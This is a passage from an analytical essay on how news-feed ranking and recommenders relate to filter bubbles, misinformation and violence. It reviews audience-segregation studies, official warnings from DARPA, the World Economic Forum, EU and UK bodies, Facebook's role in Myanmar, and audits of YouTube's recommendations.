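| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Online news was more ideologically segregated than television but far less so than people's families or friendships, and the authors found no sign that its segregation had risen since 2004. Most people read a few large sites near the political centre, and those who read extreme sites read other things too. Visitors to the website of Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited The New York Times. Someone who read only The New York Times online would have had a more liberal news diet than 95% of online news readers.

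This is strong evidence against the idea that readers with a free choice would shut out the other side, but weaker evidence against Pariser's argument. Most of the data came from before or just after autumn 2009, when Facebook and Google extended their personalization. Gentzkow and Shapiro also left out sites such as Twitter that produced no news themselves, and their main measure could not detect whether two visitors to the same site saw different stories.

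In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (2014), Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues studied an add-on for Apple's iTunes that recommended songs by artists similar to the one playing. They compared 858 people who installed it in March 2007 with 858 similar people who installed it later. The add-on read each user's music library, so the researchers could see what people had acquired before they received any recommendations.

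The share of user pairs in the first group with at least one newly acquired artist in common rose from 24% before March to 46% afterwards, while in the comparison group it stayed at about 20%. More than half of the difference arose because people with the add-on acquired far more music, which gave them more chances to overlap. When the researchers held the amount of music constant, the share still rose to 35%.

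Software that suggests more of the same can make people more alike. If one person listens only to Miles Davis and another only to Bill Evans, the software may suggest John Coltrane to both because he resembles each. Each recommendation is narrow, but the two listeners now have an artist in common. The study shows that personalization need not fragment an audience. It cannot show what happens with news, where someone may dislike a source because the other party likes it. The researchers also did not assign the add-on at random, so people may have installed it because they were already becoming more interested in music.

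In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) ran the most direct test of the filter bubble warning. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave their politics on their profiles. They scored each news story by the politics of the people who shared it, and called a story "cross-cutting" if it appealed mainly to the other side. Then they measured how many cross-cutting stories remained at each step from everything shared on Facebook to what the user clicked.

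Friendship filtered out the most cross-cutting stories, at least for liberals. About 45% of stories from random users would have been cross-cutting for liberals, but only 24% of the stories their friends shared were. For conservatives, the share fell from 40% to 35%. The ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely to appear than a congenial one for liberals, and 5% less likely for conservatives. Those figures imply that ranking reduced the cross-cutting share from 24% to between 22% and 23% for liberals, and from 35% to about 34% for conservatives. Finally, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a congenial one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

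Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did. Their figures show this for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had a slightly larger effect than what users chose to click.

Critics first objected to the sample. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, found in the supplement that only 9% of adult American users stated their politics and that fewer than half of those did so in a usable form, which left about 4% of users, presumably unusually political ones. The Facebook researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the share was 25% among active adults. They agreed that these people were more active and more likely to be men than other users, and that the results did not describe the whole public. Their preliminary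 analysis also found that people with weaker political labels had more cross-cutting news at every step. If that pattern extends to people with no label, the sample made Facebook users look more isolated than they were, and the criticism does not support Pariser's warning.

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan made a better objection in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015). He argued that nobody can weigh the influence of users' choices against the algorithm's influence, because users choose from what the algorithm shows them and the algorithm learns from what they choose. He also pointed out that the ranking had the effect Pariser predicted, though it was modest.

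Research on web browsing suggests why each side could find support. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 regular readers of online news in the United States. They found that social networks and search engines were associated with more exposure to opposing views and also with a modestly wider gap between the news that different people read. Both can happen at once if a liberal who used to read one moderate newspaper now reads two left-wing sites and an occasional conservative article that a cousin shares.

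Later assessments have mostly disputed the idea of widespread isolation. One of the two researchers behind the 2010 segregation study judged in SNS's *Social media and political polarization* (2020) that echo chambers, in which people hear only from those who agree with them, were rare and their importance overstated. Hosseinmardi (2022), in *Don't be too quick to blame social media for America's polarization*, likewise reported little evidence of large-scale echo chambers online, and thought television news had a bigger effect. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025), by researchers at New York University and elsewhere, argues that people who blame social media for echo chambers overlook how segregated by party Americans already are where they live. The researchers measured this segregation using the records of 180 million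 voters.

Pariser's central prediction, that most people would lose sight of opposing views, was wrong. He was much more accurate about the mechanism, since Facebook did select posts based on users' past behaviour. He was also right that people could not see this happening. Sandvig recalled that when an experiment on the feed caused controversy in 2014, many users did not know that Facebook filtered it at all.

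The exposure studies do not test one of Pariser's predictions, that news about homelessness and prisons would lose space to posts about marathons and onion soup. They compare left-wing with right-wing news, and a feed could give equal space to both parties' views while carrying hardly any serious news.

### Why contact does not prevent hostility

Pariser and Sunstein both hoped that people who saw more of the other side would understand it better. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. This gap can widen even while people see plenty of opposing news. The isolation index and the count of cross-cutting stories measure only what news reaches people, not how they respond to it.

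Gentzkow and Shapiro warned about their own results that people with different views can read the same report and draw different conclusions, even if they reason correctly from what they already believe. Suppose two voters each think there is an even chance that the mayor took a bribe, and a newspaper then reports that she did. One voter trusts the newspaper and thinks it is four times as likely to print such a story if it is true as if it is false. This voter should now be 80% sure of the bribe. The other thinks the newspaper would attack this mayor whatever the facts, and stays at 50%. The first may also come to think that the second is excusing corruption, and the second that the first is gullible.

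The political scientist Diana Mutz, whom Sandvig quotes, said that people who are very interested in politics expose themselves to everything, but sometimes to mock it or argue against it. *Pointing at the Wrong Villain* (Weinberger, 2017) reports the media theorist Clay Shirky's suggestion that some polarization comes from discovering how many people hold beliefs that seem crazy and dangerous. If so, a filter bubble would have kept people calmer. Both accounts explain how exposure to opposing views could increase hostility, but measuring how much hostility ranking causes requires experiments that change people's feeds.

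Studies of exposure also score a liberal post the same whether it was picked at random or because it was likely to draw an angry comment from a conservative. Pariser had asked the companies to show people other points of view, and a feed full of posts picked to provoke them would satisfy that request.

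## Warnings from official and international bodies about false information

In the eight years after Pariser's appeal to engineers, a military research agency, a business forum, an expert panel in Brussels, a committee of British MPs and the Council of Europe issued warnings about social media, most of them about false information. In most of these documents, they hardly discussed engagement ranking and instead blamed foreign powers, careless users or political consultants, so the warnings don't prove that officials knew what engagement ranking would do.

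### Hostile campaigns and sudden rumours

In July 2011, two months after Pariser's book came out, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited scientists to build software that could detect propaganda on social media. Its call for proposals, *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), offered about $42 million over three years for tools to track how ideas and deceptive messages spread, recognize organized campaigns, identify the people behind them and respond to an adversary's messages.

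In one example, which DARPA gave without names, rumours about a person's whereabouts had spread online and people were calling for a crowd to storm the place. Officials who happened to be watching put out messages that dispelled the rumour, but DARPA wanted to rely less on luck. It suggested testing the software on a closed network of two to five thousand volunteers or in an online role-playing game. In either setting, a team of mock adversaries would plant campaigns for the researchers to find.

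DARPA was right that hostile campaigns were coming. By 2013, Russia's Internet Research Agency was using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube to influence Americans. But DARPA's account of the danger did not include ranking. The agency saw social media as a place that armed forces would have to defend and could also use, and its list of relevant technologies included bots and automatically generated content. It asked nothing of Facebook or legislators. In *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, Rand Waltzman, who ran the programme, says it cost about $50 million in the end and produced more than 200 papers, all public.

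The World Economic Forum issued a better-known warning in January 2013, when a chapter of its *Global Risks 2013* report introduced the term "digital wildfire" for false or provocative information that spreads online and does serious harm before anyone can correct it. The chapter said the danger was greatest when tension was already high, or when like-minded people passed a story among themselves and resisted correction. False stories were harder to spot in private channels such as text messages and networks of Facebook friends.

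The Forum could point to recent cases. In 2012, 30,000 people from Assam fled Bangalore after text messages warned that they would be attacked. *Stamping out digital wildfires* (Siddiqi, 2013), a post on the Forum's website, added the attacks on centuries-old Buddhist temples in Bangladesh that September. A mob had formed after someone tagged a Buddhist man on Facebook in a picture of a desecrated Koran.

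The chapter was partly prescient, because it described a mechanism and the circumstances in which that mechanism would do the most damage. But it attributed the danger to the speed of the network and the inexperience of its users, and left out engagement ranking, which Facebook had by then used for three years. It also gave no date or rate for future digital wildfires, and events it cited from 2012 already fitted its definition of one, so the forecast could hardly have been wrong.

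They proposed no rules for platforms, partly because they feared that governments would use such rules for censorship. They hoped instead for a "global digital ethos" of scepticism and responsibility, with help from browser tools that flag doubtful claims. They were encouraged by an example from Hurricane Sandy, when a false tweet that the floor of the New York Stock Exchange was under water got fewer retweets than the correction. Their opening example was the panic that a radio version of *The War of the Worlds* supposedly caused in 1938. Later in 2013, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that this panic was largely a newspaper myth.

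The Forum's warning led to academic research on digital wildfires but not to regulation. In 2024, experts surveyed by the Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

### A European panel on personalized news

One official document from these years did blame the software that selects what people see. The European Commission had asked four people, led by former Latvian president Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, to advise it on press freedom. Their report, *A free and pluralistic media to sustain European democracy* (Vīķe-Freiberga, Däubler-Gmelin and colleagues, 2013), cited Sunstein and warned that search engines and social networks might enclose readers in a "filter bubble". It recommended that services with heavily personalized search results or newsfeeds let users turn personalization off, either for one query or until further notice.

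They worried mainly that filtering would narrow what people saw, treated false information as a side issue, and did not connect the filtering with engagement or advertising. They called the effect on democracy "undoubtedly" a potentially negative one, but a few pages later they remarked that newspaper readers had always skipped some pages, and that online filtering would differ from what had always existed only if the internet kept people from meeting face to face. They objected more firmly to filtering that users did not know about. They called the research unclear and asked the EU to fund long-term studies.

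Personalization was one of many subjects in the document's 30 recommendations, and others alarmed critics more. The panel wanted national media councils with the power to fine publishers and remove people's status as journalists. Hughes (2013), in *Not the route to free media*, argued that the recommendations would endanger press freedom, and disputed the panel's view that "journalism" would lose its meaning if it covered everyone who can type. The Commission opened two public consultations that March, according to Inforrm, a blog on media law. The off switch for personalization became law only with the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user.

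### Parliaments and ministers after 2016

A committee of British MPs took up the subject of false information in 2017, when engagement ranking was already eight years old and the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election had made "fake news" a political issue. Its reports therefore described existing problems more than they predicted future ones. The committee published an interim report in July 2018 and a final one in February 2019, after hearing 73 witnesses.

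In its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee argued that platforms depend on advertising and so will always favour whatever raises profit. It added that people share negative stories more than positive ones, and that algorithms will therefore "always" put negative stories first. The only source it cited for this was its own interim report.

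The committee's argument is incomplete because shares were only one part of Facebook's score, so the order of posts depended on how much weight each part received. People also don't always share bad news more. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined nearly 7,000 New York Times articles and found that readers were more likely to e-mail positive ones. Anger and anxiety also increased sharing, while sadness reduced it. The committee could more safely have said that ranking favours whatever excites people. It came close to saying this about Facebook's new feature for local petitions, where it expected the most contentious issues to bring the most engagement and revenue.

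These passages are a small part of the report, which deals much more with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, and with Russian interference and the rules for political advertising. The MPs' proposals had a similar emphasis. They wanted a code of conduct written into law and a new legal category that would make companies liable for harmful posts once someone had identified them. The interim report had also called for a levy on social media companies to fund digital literacy lessons, as the legal bulletin IRIS Merlin noted. A company could have met all these demands by deleting posts and paying the levy, without changing its formula.

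In its reply to the interim report, the government did not respond to the proposal for a new legal category. It replied to the final report in May 2019, according to the timeline on UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* page. The Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, requires platforms to consider how their algorithms spread illegal material and material harmful to children, but it does not cover most legal falsehoods aimed at adults.

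Five days before the MPs' final report, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represented 47 governments, adopted its *Declaration on the Manipulative Capabilities of Algorithmic Processes* (2019). The declaration discusses algorithms in general rather than ranked feeds in particular, and warns that personalized persuasion may weaken people's "cognitive autonomy", their ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. The ministers recognized that systems which optimize for a target at large scale put some values ahead of others. But they offered no evidence of harm and no test for telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and asked member states to debate where that line falls. They also encouraged states to consider new legal protections and to teach digital skills. Neither the declaration nor the longer recommendation on algorithms and human rights that followed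 in April 2020 was binding.

### What the US Federal Trade Commission was doing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency with the most direct authority over Facebook's conduct toward its users, focused on privacy during these years. In November 2011 it announced a settlement of charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The settlement order required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to submit to outside privacy audits for twenty years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

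One of the FTC's main complaints concerned changes Facebook made in December 2009, within weeks of switching to engagement ranking, but the case was about who could see a user's friends list. The FTC asked about engagement directly in December 2020, when it ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they measured and promoted it and how they used algorithms. Its staff published their findings in 2024.

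### Does false news travel faster?

The Forum's hope that users would learn to prefer corrections rested largely on the example of one hurricane. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) tested that hope on a much larger set of cases in *The Spread of True and False News Online*. They traced every chain of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 that carried stories six fact-checking organizations had judged true or false. There were about 126,000 chains, involving some 3 million people.

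False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of retweet chains for false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. Removing bots from the data did not change the result. People who replied to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, which fits the researchers' suggestion that false stories spread more because they were novel.

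This finding concerns stories doubtful enough for a fact-checker to investigate, though newspapers often reported it as a finding about all news. Most true news is never doubtful enough to be investigated. The researchers did get similar results from a sample that no fact-checker had examined, in which students judged what was true.

In *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data and found that true and false stories which reached equal numbers of people had spread in nearly the same pattern. False stories, it seems, were simply more infectious, and a small difference in infectiousness matters a great deal. If every post of a story leads on average to r further retweets, and r is below 1, the expected total is

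1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.8 a story ends with 5 posts on average, and with r at 0.9 it ends with 10.

For most of the years in the study, Twitter's feed was chronological, so false news could spread faster than true news without any engagement ranking. This supports the Forum, which had blamed the way people pass things on, better than it supports the British MPs. But ranking could still increase the spread. Software that shows a post to more people because they are likely to retweet it could raise r from 0.9 to 0.95, which would double the expected total again.

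Whether ranking does this is less certain. Giulio Corsi's *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2024) compared the view counts of 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from January 2023, and found that those linking to unreliable sites got more views than the rest. That study was observational, and an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 election suggested the opposite. Users whom researchers moved to a chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, although Facebook was then taking emergency measures against such sources in its ranked feed.

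### How many people see it?

A false story can spread quickly and still reach few people. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research on exposure in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory material. A small fringe sees a lot of it, and many in that group seek it out.

Much of the evidence comes from matching Twitter accounts to American voter records. In *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2019), Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched 16,442 voters to their accounts and counted the links posted by accounts they followed. One percent of the voters accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sites. A larger study of the 2020 election, *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter* (2024), found that 2,107 people, or 0.3% of a panel of more than 660,000 voters, posted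 80% of the links to such sites. About 5% of the voters in the panel followed them.

The hostile campaigns that DARPA had worried about show the same pattern. Gregory Eady and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2023) studied nearly 1,500 Americans on Twitter and found that 1% of them accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts active in 2016. Most were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

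Counting links to known fake news sites may miss much of the harm. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) ran experiments to measure how much headlines lowered people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They then multiplied each story's estimated effect by the number of times Facebook users had seen it in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered willingness more per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, 0.3% of all views of vaccine-related links. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it an estimated 46 times as much in total. The most viewed of these was an accurate Chicago Tribune report on a doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination, which Facebook users saw nearly 55 million times.

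None of the official warnings raised the possibility that a true story from a respectable newspaper could do more harm than all the flagged falsehoods together. Ranking could matter a good deal in such a case, because a formula that rewards reactions does not distinguish a lie from an alarming fact.

Average exposure in the United States is also a poor test of the digital wildfire forecast, which concerned rare outbreaks in tense places. Budak and colleagues themselves caution that the research comes mostly from the United States and western Europe, while platforms put less effort into moderation elsewhere. In 2018 mobs in India killed more than twenty people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, which delivers messages in order without ranking them. The same year, UN investigators criticized Facebook's role in spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the company ranked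 users' feeds.

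## Facebook in Myanmar, 2013 to 2018

The people who warned Facebook about Myanmar were more specific than most earlier critics. They described the threat to one minority in one country, showed the company actual posts, and made their case to its staff in person.

Myanmar is a mostly Buddhist country of about 51 million people. The Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, had faced discrimination and violence there for decades. In 2012, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine killed nearly 200 people and displaced about 140,000, mainly Rohingya. Almost nobody in Myanmar was online at the time. Around 2013, the price of SIM cards fell sharply and mobile carriers began offering free data for Facebook, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook still can't shake hate speech in Myanmar*. By 2018, Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the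 population.

### The warnings and Facebook's response

At first, informed people disagreed about the danger. Government officials worried in 2012 and 2013 that posts attacking Muslims could cause unrest, according to WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. But in 2013 a Human Rights Watch official largely dismissed the idea that Facebook could play a major role, and thought the pamphlets that monks and nationalists had handed out before the 2012 violence were worse. Some activists also feared that the government, which had restricted the internet during the monks' uprising of 2007, would use hate speech as an excuse for censorship.

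In November 2013 Aela Callan, a foreign correspondent on a fellowship at Stanford University, met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president of global communications, to discuss hate speech and fake user pages. Schrage referred her to the company's project to bring the internet to poorer countries and to two other officials. Callan later said that none of them could deal with the problem. She returned to Facebook's headquarters in March 2014 with a member of a Myanmar technology group and learned that the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese.

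Matt Schissler, a researcher who had worked in Myanmar, spoke with and wrote to Facebook staff from March to December 2014. He and other activists sent them examples, including a page whose title called for the genocide of all Muslims. Schissler also belonged to a private Facebook group where activists and company employees discussed such cases. The activists complained there that reporting a post took many steps, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

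During these exchanges, a riot broke out in Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. On 2 July 2014, a crowd of hundreds surrounded a teashop whose Muslim owner had been falsely accused of raping a Buddhist employee. The accusation first appeared on a blog and spread widely once it reached Facebook. Facebook had no office in Myanmar and nobody knew how to reach the company, so an official in the president's office called Chris Tun, head of the consulting firm Deloitte in Myanmar. WIRED reported that Tun tried into the night to contact Facebook's staff in the United States but failed. The government blocked the site. Over several days, one Muslim and one Buddhist died and around 20 other people were injured.

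That same month Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy chief for the Asia-Pacific region, promised in Yangon that the company would publish its rules in Burmese, which it did 14 months later.

Facebook employees heard two of the 2015 warnings at the company's headquarters. In March, Schissler spoke to more than a dozen employees about anti-Muslim violence and Facebook's part in it. In May, David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told employees that Facebook risked doing in Myanmar what radio stations had done in Rwanda in 1994, when their broadcasts incited mass killing. Madden later said the problem "couldn't have been presented to them more clearly", MIT Technology Review reported.

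Facebook did respond. It had local groups help translate its rules and its reporting forms, but it employed very few people who could read the reports. The published counts of Burmese-speaking reviewers come from several sources and do not fit together perfectly:

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | 1 |
| Early 2015 | 2 |
| End of 2015 | 4 |
| August 2018 | about 60, working for an outside firm |

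The count for the end of 2015 comes from Kissane's detailed history of the episode, *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*. Even 60 reviewers meant only one for every 300,000 users.

In September 2017, local groups were still finding and reporting some dangerous messages themselves. Chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and warned Muslims that Buddhists would. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told an interviewer in 2018 that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six civil society groups from Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages, which had by then circulated for days. Zuckerberg apologized for not giving the groups enough credit. Messenger does not rank messages by engagement, so a recommender did not help spread these rumours.

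### The violence of 2017 and the inquiries

On 25 August 2017, an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts in northern Rakhine. Myanmar's security forces responded with what they called clearance operations. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026). The six dissenters had no doubt that the security forces had committed serious abuses, but thought the forces might have intended to drive out or punish the Rohingya rather than destroy them.

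In March 2018, within months of the attacks, a UN investigator said Facebook had "turned into a beast". The UN's fact-finding mission was more careful in its report that autumn. It found that hatred was common on Facebook, called the platform a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, and described Facebook's response as slow and ineffective. But it also wrote that the extent to which posts had led to real violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined".

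Facebook then published *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which it had commissioned and paid for. BSR, a non-profit consultancy on business and human rights, carried out the assessment from May to September 2018 and kept control of the text. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using it to create division and incite violence. Alex Warofka (2018) accepted this on the company's behalf in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* and agreed that it "can and should do more".

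Facebook admitted that it had done too little to stop others from abusing its service, but not that the service itself made the abuse worse. BSR's own summary of its assessment, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), likewise emphasized a minority of malicious users, a public new to the internet and the weak rule of law. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed press reports that treated it as a confession.

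### Posts left online and the army's network

Facebook could have contributed to the violence by leaving hateful posts online, by giving the army a place to run propaganda, or by ranking hateful posts highly. Each would call for a different remedy.

The evidence that Facebook left hateful posts online is very strong. In August 2018 Reuters, working with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar. Some had been online for as long as six years. One, from December 2013, urged people to fight the Rohingya the way Hitler fought the Jews. Such posts broke Facebook's own rules against violent and dehumanizing speech, and reviewers who read Burmese could have removed them without any change to the ranking. Facebook's automated systems were a poor substitute for these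 reviewers. A company official told Reuters that the systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese because of how its fonts often appear on screens.

The army's network was a separate problem because its posts came from people whose job was to deceive. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on the operation, which had begun several years earlier. They set up pages that seemed to belong to pop stars and other celebrities, gathered followers and then used the pages to spread false stories about Muslims. In August 2018 Facebook had removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to the military, including that of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing. Almost 12 million people had followed them.

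The International Court of Justice discussed this network in a separate passage of its judgment and considered hate speech among the factors that might show an intent to destroy the Rohingya. But it held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Direct and public incitement is a narrow legal offence, so the vote does not show that the propaganda had no effect.

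It is still hard to say what effect the army's propaganda on Facebook had. Soldiers did much of the killing, and the army could have ordered its attacks without Facebook. The propaganda may have had more influence on the civilians who joined in, or on a public that might otherwise have objected. The army also did not need ranking to reach its audience, because people who followed what they thought was a singer's page would have received its posts in a chronological feed too.

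### Amnesty International's case against the ranking

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the fullest argument that Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence. Amnesty argues that Facebook ranked posts by engagement to sell more advertising, and that the software showed hateful posts to more people because they drew strong reactions. This encouraged the people who wrote them to write more. Amnesty therefore holds that the company, now called Meta, promoted hateful posts as well as failing to remove them, and that it owes the Rohingya compensation.

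In support, Amnesty cites Rohingya refugees, earlier investigations and internal documents that a former employee leaked in 2021, in which Facebook's staff described how its ranking and recommendations could spread harmful material. The document most directly relevant to Myanmar is about a video of Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for preaching against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from people who watched it after Facebook suggested it to them when they had watched something else. This is good evidence that a recommender spread anti-Muslim material in Myanmar, but the document dates from 2020, three years after the massacres, and covers suggested videos rather than the main feed.

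Amnesty has no measurement from before August 2017 of how much the ranking increased the hatred people saw. A comparison over time would not supply one, because Facebook adopted engagement ranking in 2009 and arrived in Myanmar in 2011, so the country never had a purely chronological Facebook. The switch to "meaningful social interactions" came in 2018, so it cannot have caused the violence of 2017.

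Data on reactions are ambiguous too. Raymond Serrato, a digital researcher, examined about 15,000 posts by supporters of a Buddhist nationalist movement and found that interactions jumped by 200% around 24 and 25 August 2017. But the armed group's attacks came on the same days, and news of them would have drawn more reactions however the feed ordered posts. A better test, which only Facebook had the records to run, would take the posts available to a sample of Burmese users in a month such as July 2017 and compare how many of the top 50 were hateful when sorted by the ranking system and when sorted by time.

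The violence of 2012 also weakens any claim that ranking was necessary. It broke out when only 1.1% of the population used the internet, according to Reuters. Ranking could still have made later violence worse.

Even with perfect data, nobody could divide the blame neatly between ranking and poor moderation. In an invented example, a hateful post would reach 10,000 people in a chronological feed and 30,000 in a ranked one, and a competent reviewer would remove it after 1,000 had seen it. Starting from the ranked feed without moderation, removing the post would prevent 29,000 views, and switching to a chronological feed would prevent 20,000. Together these far exceed the 30,000 total because each remedy would prevent many of the same views. Ranking does the most damage where moderation is weakest, and moderation in Myanmar was very weak.

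Meta did not address the argument about ranking in its public reply to Amnesty. Rafael Frankel, one of its policy directors, said the company supported efforts to hold the army accountable, took advice from local groups, and had given data to UN investigators and to The Gambia, which brought the genocide case.

### The lawsuits

A court might have compelled Meta to produce the missing records, but no court has yet ruled on causation. In 2021 a Rohingya refugee, later joined by a second plaintiff, filed a class action in California seeking at least $150 billion. The trial court dismissed it because it was filed too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026).

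That reason was Section 230, the 1996 American law under which a website is not liable as the publisher of what its users post. The plaintiffs argued that their complaint was about a badly designed product. The judges answered that, under the circuit's earlier decisions, choosing which posts to recommend is part of publishing them. They added that the complaint did not plausibly show that the algorithm had treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others. That answer satisfies the legal test but does not address Amnesty's argument that a formula neutral on its face favours hatred because hatred gets reactions.

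All three judges thought the circuit had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, wrote that recommending posts should not count as publishing, and cited a 2024 ruling against TikTok in which another appeals court treated the platform's recommendations as its own speech. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that Meta was opposing that request in June 2026.

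The complaint also said that users could write posts in Burmese but could report them only through an English interface. The activists had told Facebook nearly the same thing in 2014. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2025 that Section 230 does not bar some claims about faulty reporting tools. But it held that the plaintiffs had forfeited this argument, because they mentioned it only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply.

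### What the activists foresaw

These warnings do better than any before them on the test for foresight set out earlier. Callan, Schissler and Madden gave the warnings two to four years before the massacres of 2017. They identified the likely victims and described how false rumours and fake accounts turned people against those victims. Madden's comparison with Rwanda set no date, but it predicted mass killing and could easily have proved wrong. The Mandalay riot also gave Facebook an early case to learn from.

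But their warnings were mostly private, so they count against Facebook's managers more than against legislators. Sceptics in 2013 also had good reasons for doubt.

The published accounts of these meetings record complaints about hate speech, fake accounts and the reporting system, and hardly mention how Facebook ordered its feed. Outsiders could see a moderation failure by reporting a post and finding it still there a week later, but they had no way to see how many people would have seen the same post under a different ranking formula. The activists therefore foresaw violence that Facebook might have helped to prevent with a few dozen more Burmese speakers, but there is little sign that they foresaw harm from engagement ranking.

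## YouTube and the claim that recommendations radicalize viewers

Outsiders can observe YouTube's recommender more easily than Facebook's because YouTube shows a list of suggested videos beside each video. Starting in 2016, a former employee used these lists to argue that YouTube was steering people toward conspiracy theories.

### Chaslot's audits and Tufekci's article

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer with a doctorate in computer science, worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011. In 2018 he told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that he had noticed the software promoting videos about a flat earth and the dangers of vaccines. He wanted to build algorithms that would lead people out of such bubbles, but his manager advised against it. Chaslot says he carried on and the company fired him. Google and YouTube did not respond when MIT Technology Review (2018) asked about his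 dismissal. One of his prototypes, from 2011, started with what a person had searched for, such as a Ford Focus, then showed other cars further down the page, followed by unrelated interests from earlier searches, such as ice skating.

A year later, in *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2019), Chaslot wrote that increasing the time people spent on YouTube had "seemed harmless" when it was his job. He wrote that he could see only now that the consequences had been "unintended—but not unpredictable". The two accounts may be compatible, since he could have disliked some of the videos without objecting to the goal. But both are recollections, and Fischhoff's experiments show that people easily overestimate what they once foresaw.

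Chaslot's audits are better evidence of what he knew, because he published them as he went along. His software ran a search, opened a video and then repeatedly followed YouTube's suggestions. In his analysis, quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), more than 80% of the videos suggested on the eve of the 2016 election favoured Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton". Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017) reported that 70% of the suggestions after a video on climate change called climate change a hoax. Academic work from 2015 had already examined whether the recommender amplified far-right videos, according to *In Times of Crisis* (2025), a paper on French politics on YouTube.

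Chaslot picked the search terms himself, and his software collected the suggestions YouTube would give someone with no viewing history. He also had no figures for what other videos were available. If most of the election videos on YouTube in 2016 favoured Trump, a random selection would have favoured Trump too. He could not find out how often real people saw a suggestion, either. His example was a school-shooting video with 2.5 million views. YouTube might have recommended it 50 million times or only 500,000. In the second case, recommendations could account for at most a fifth of the views.

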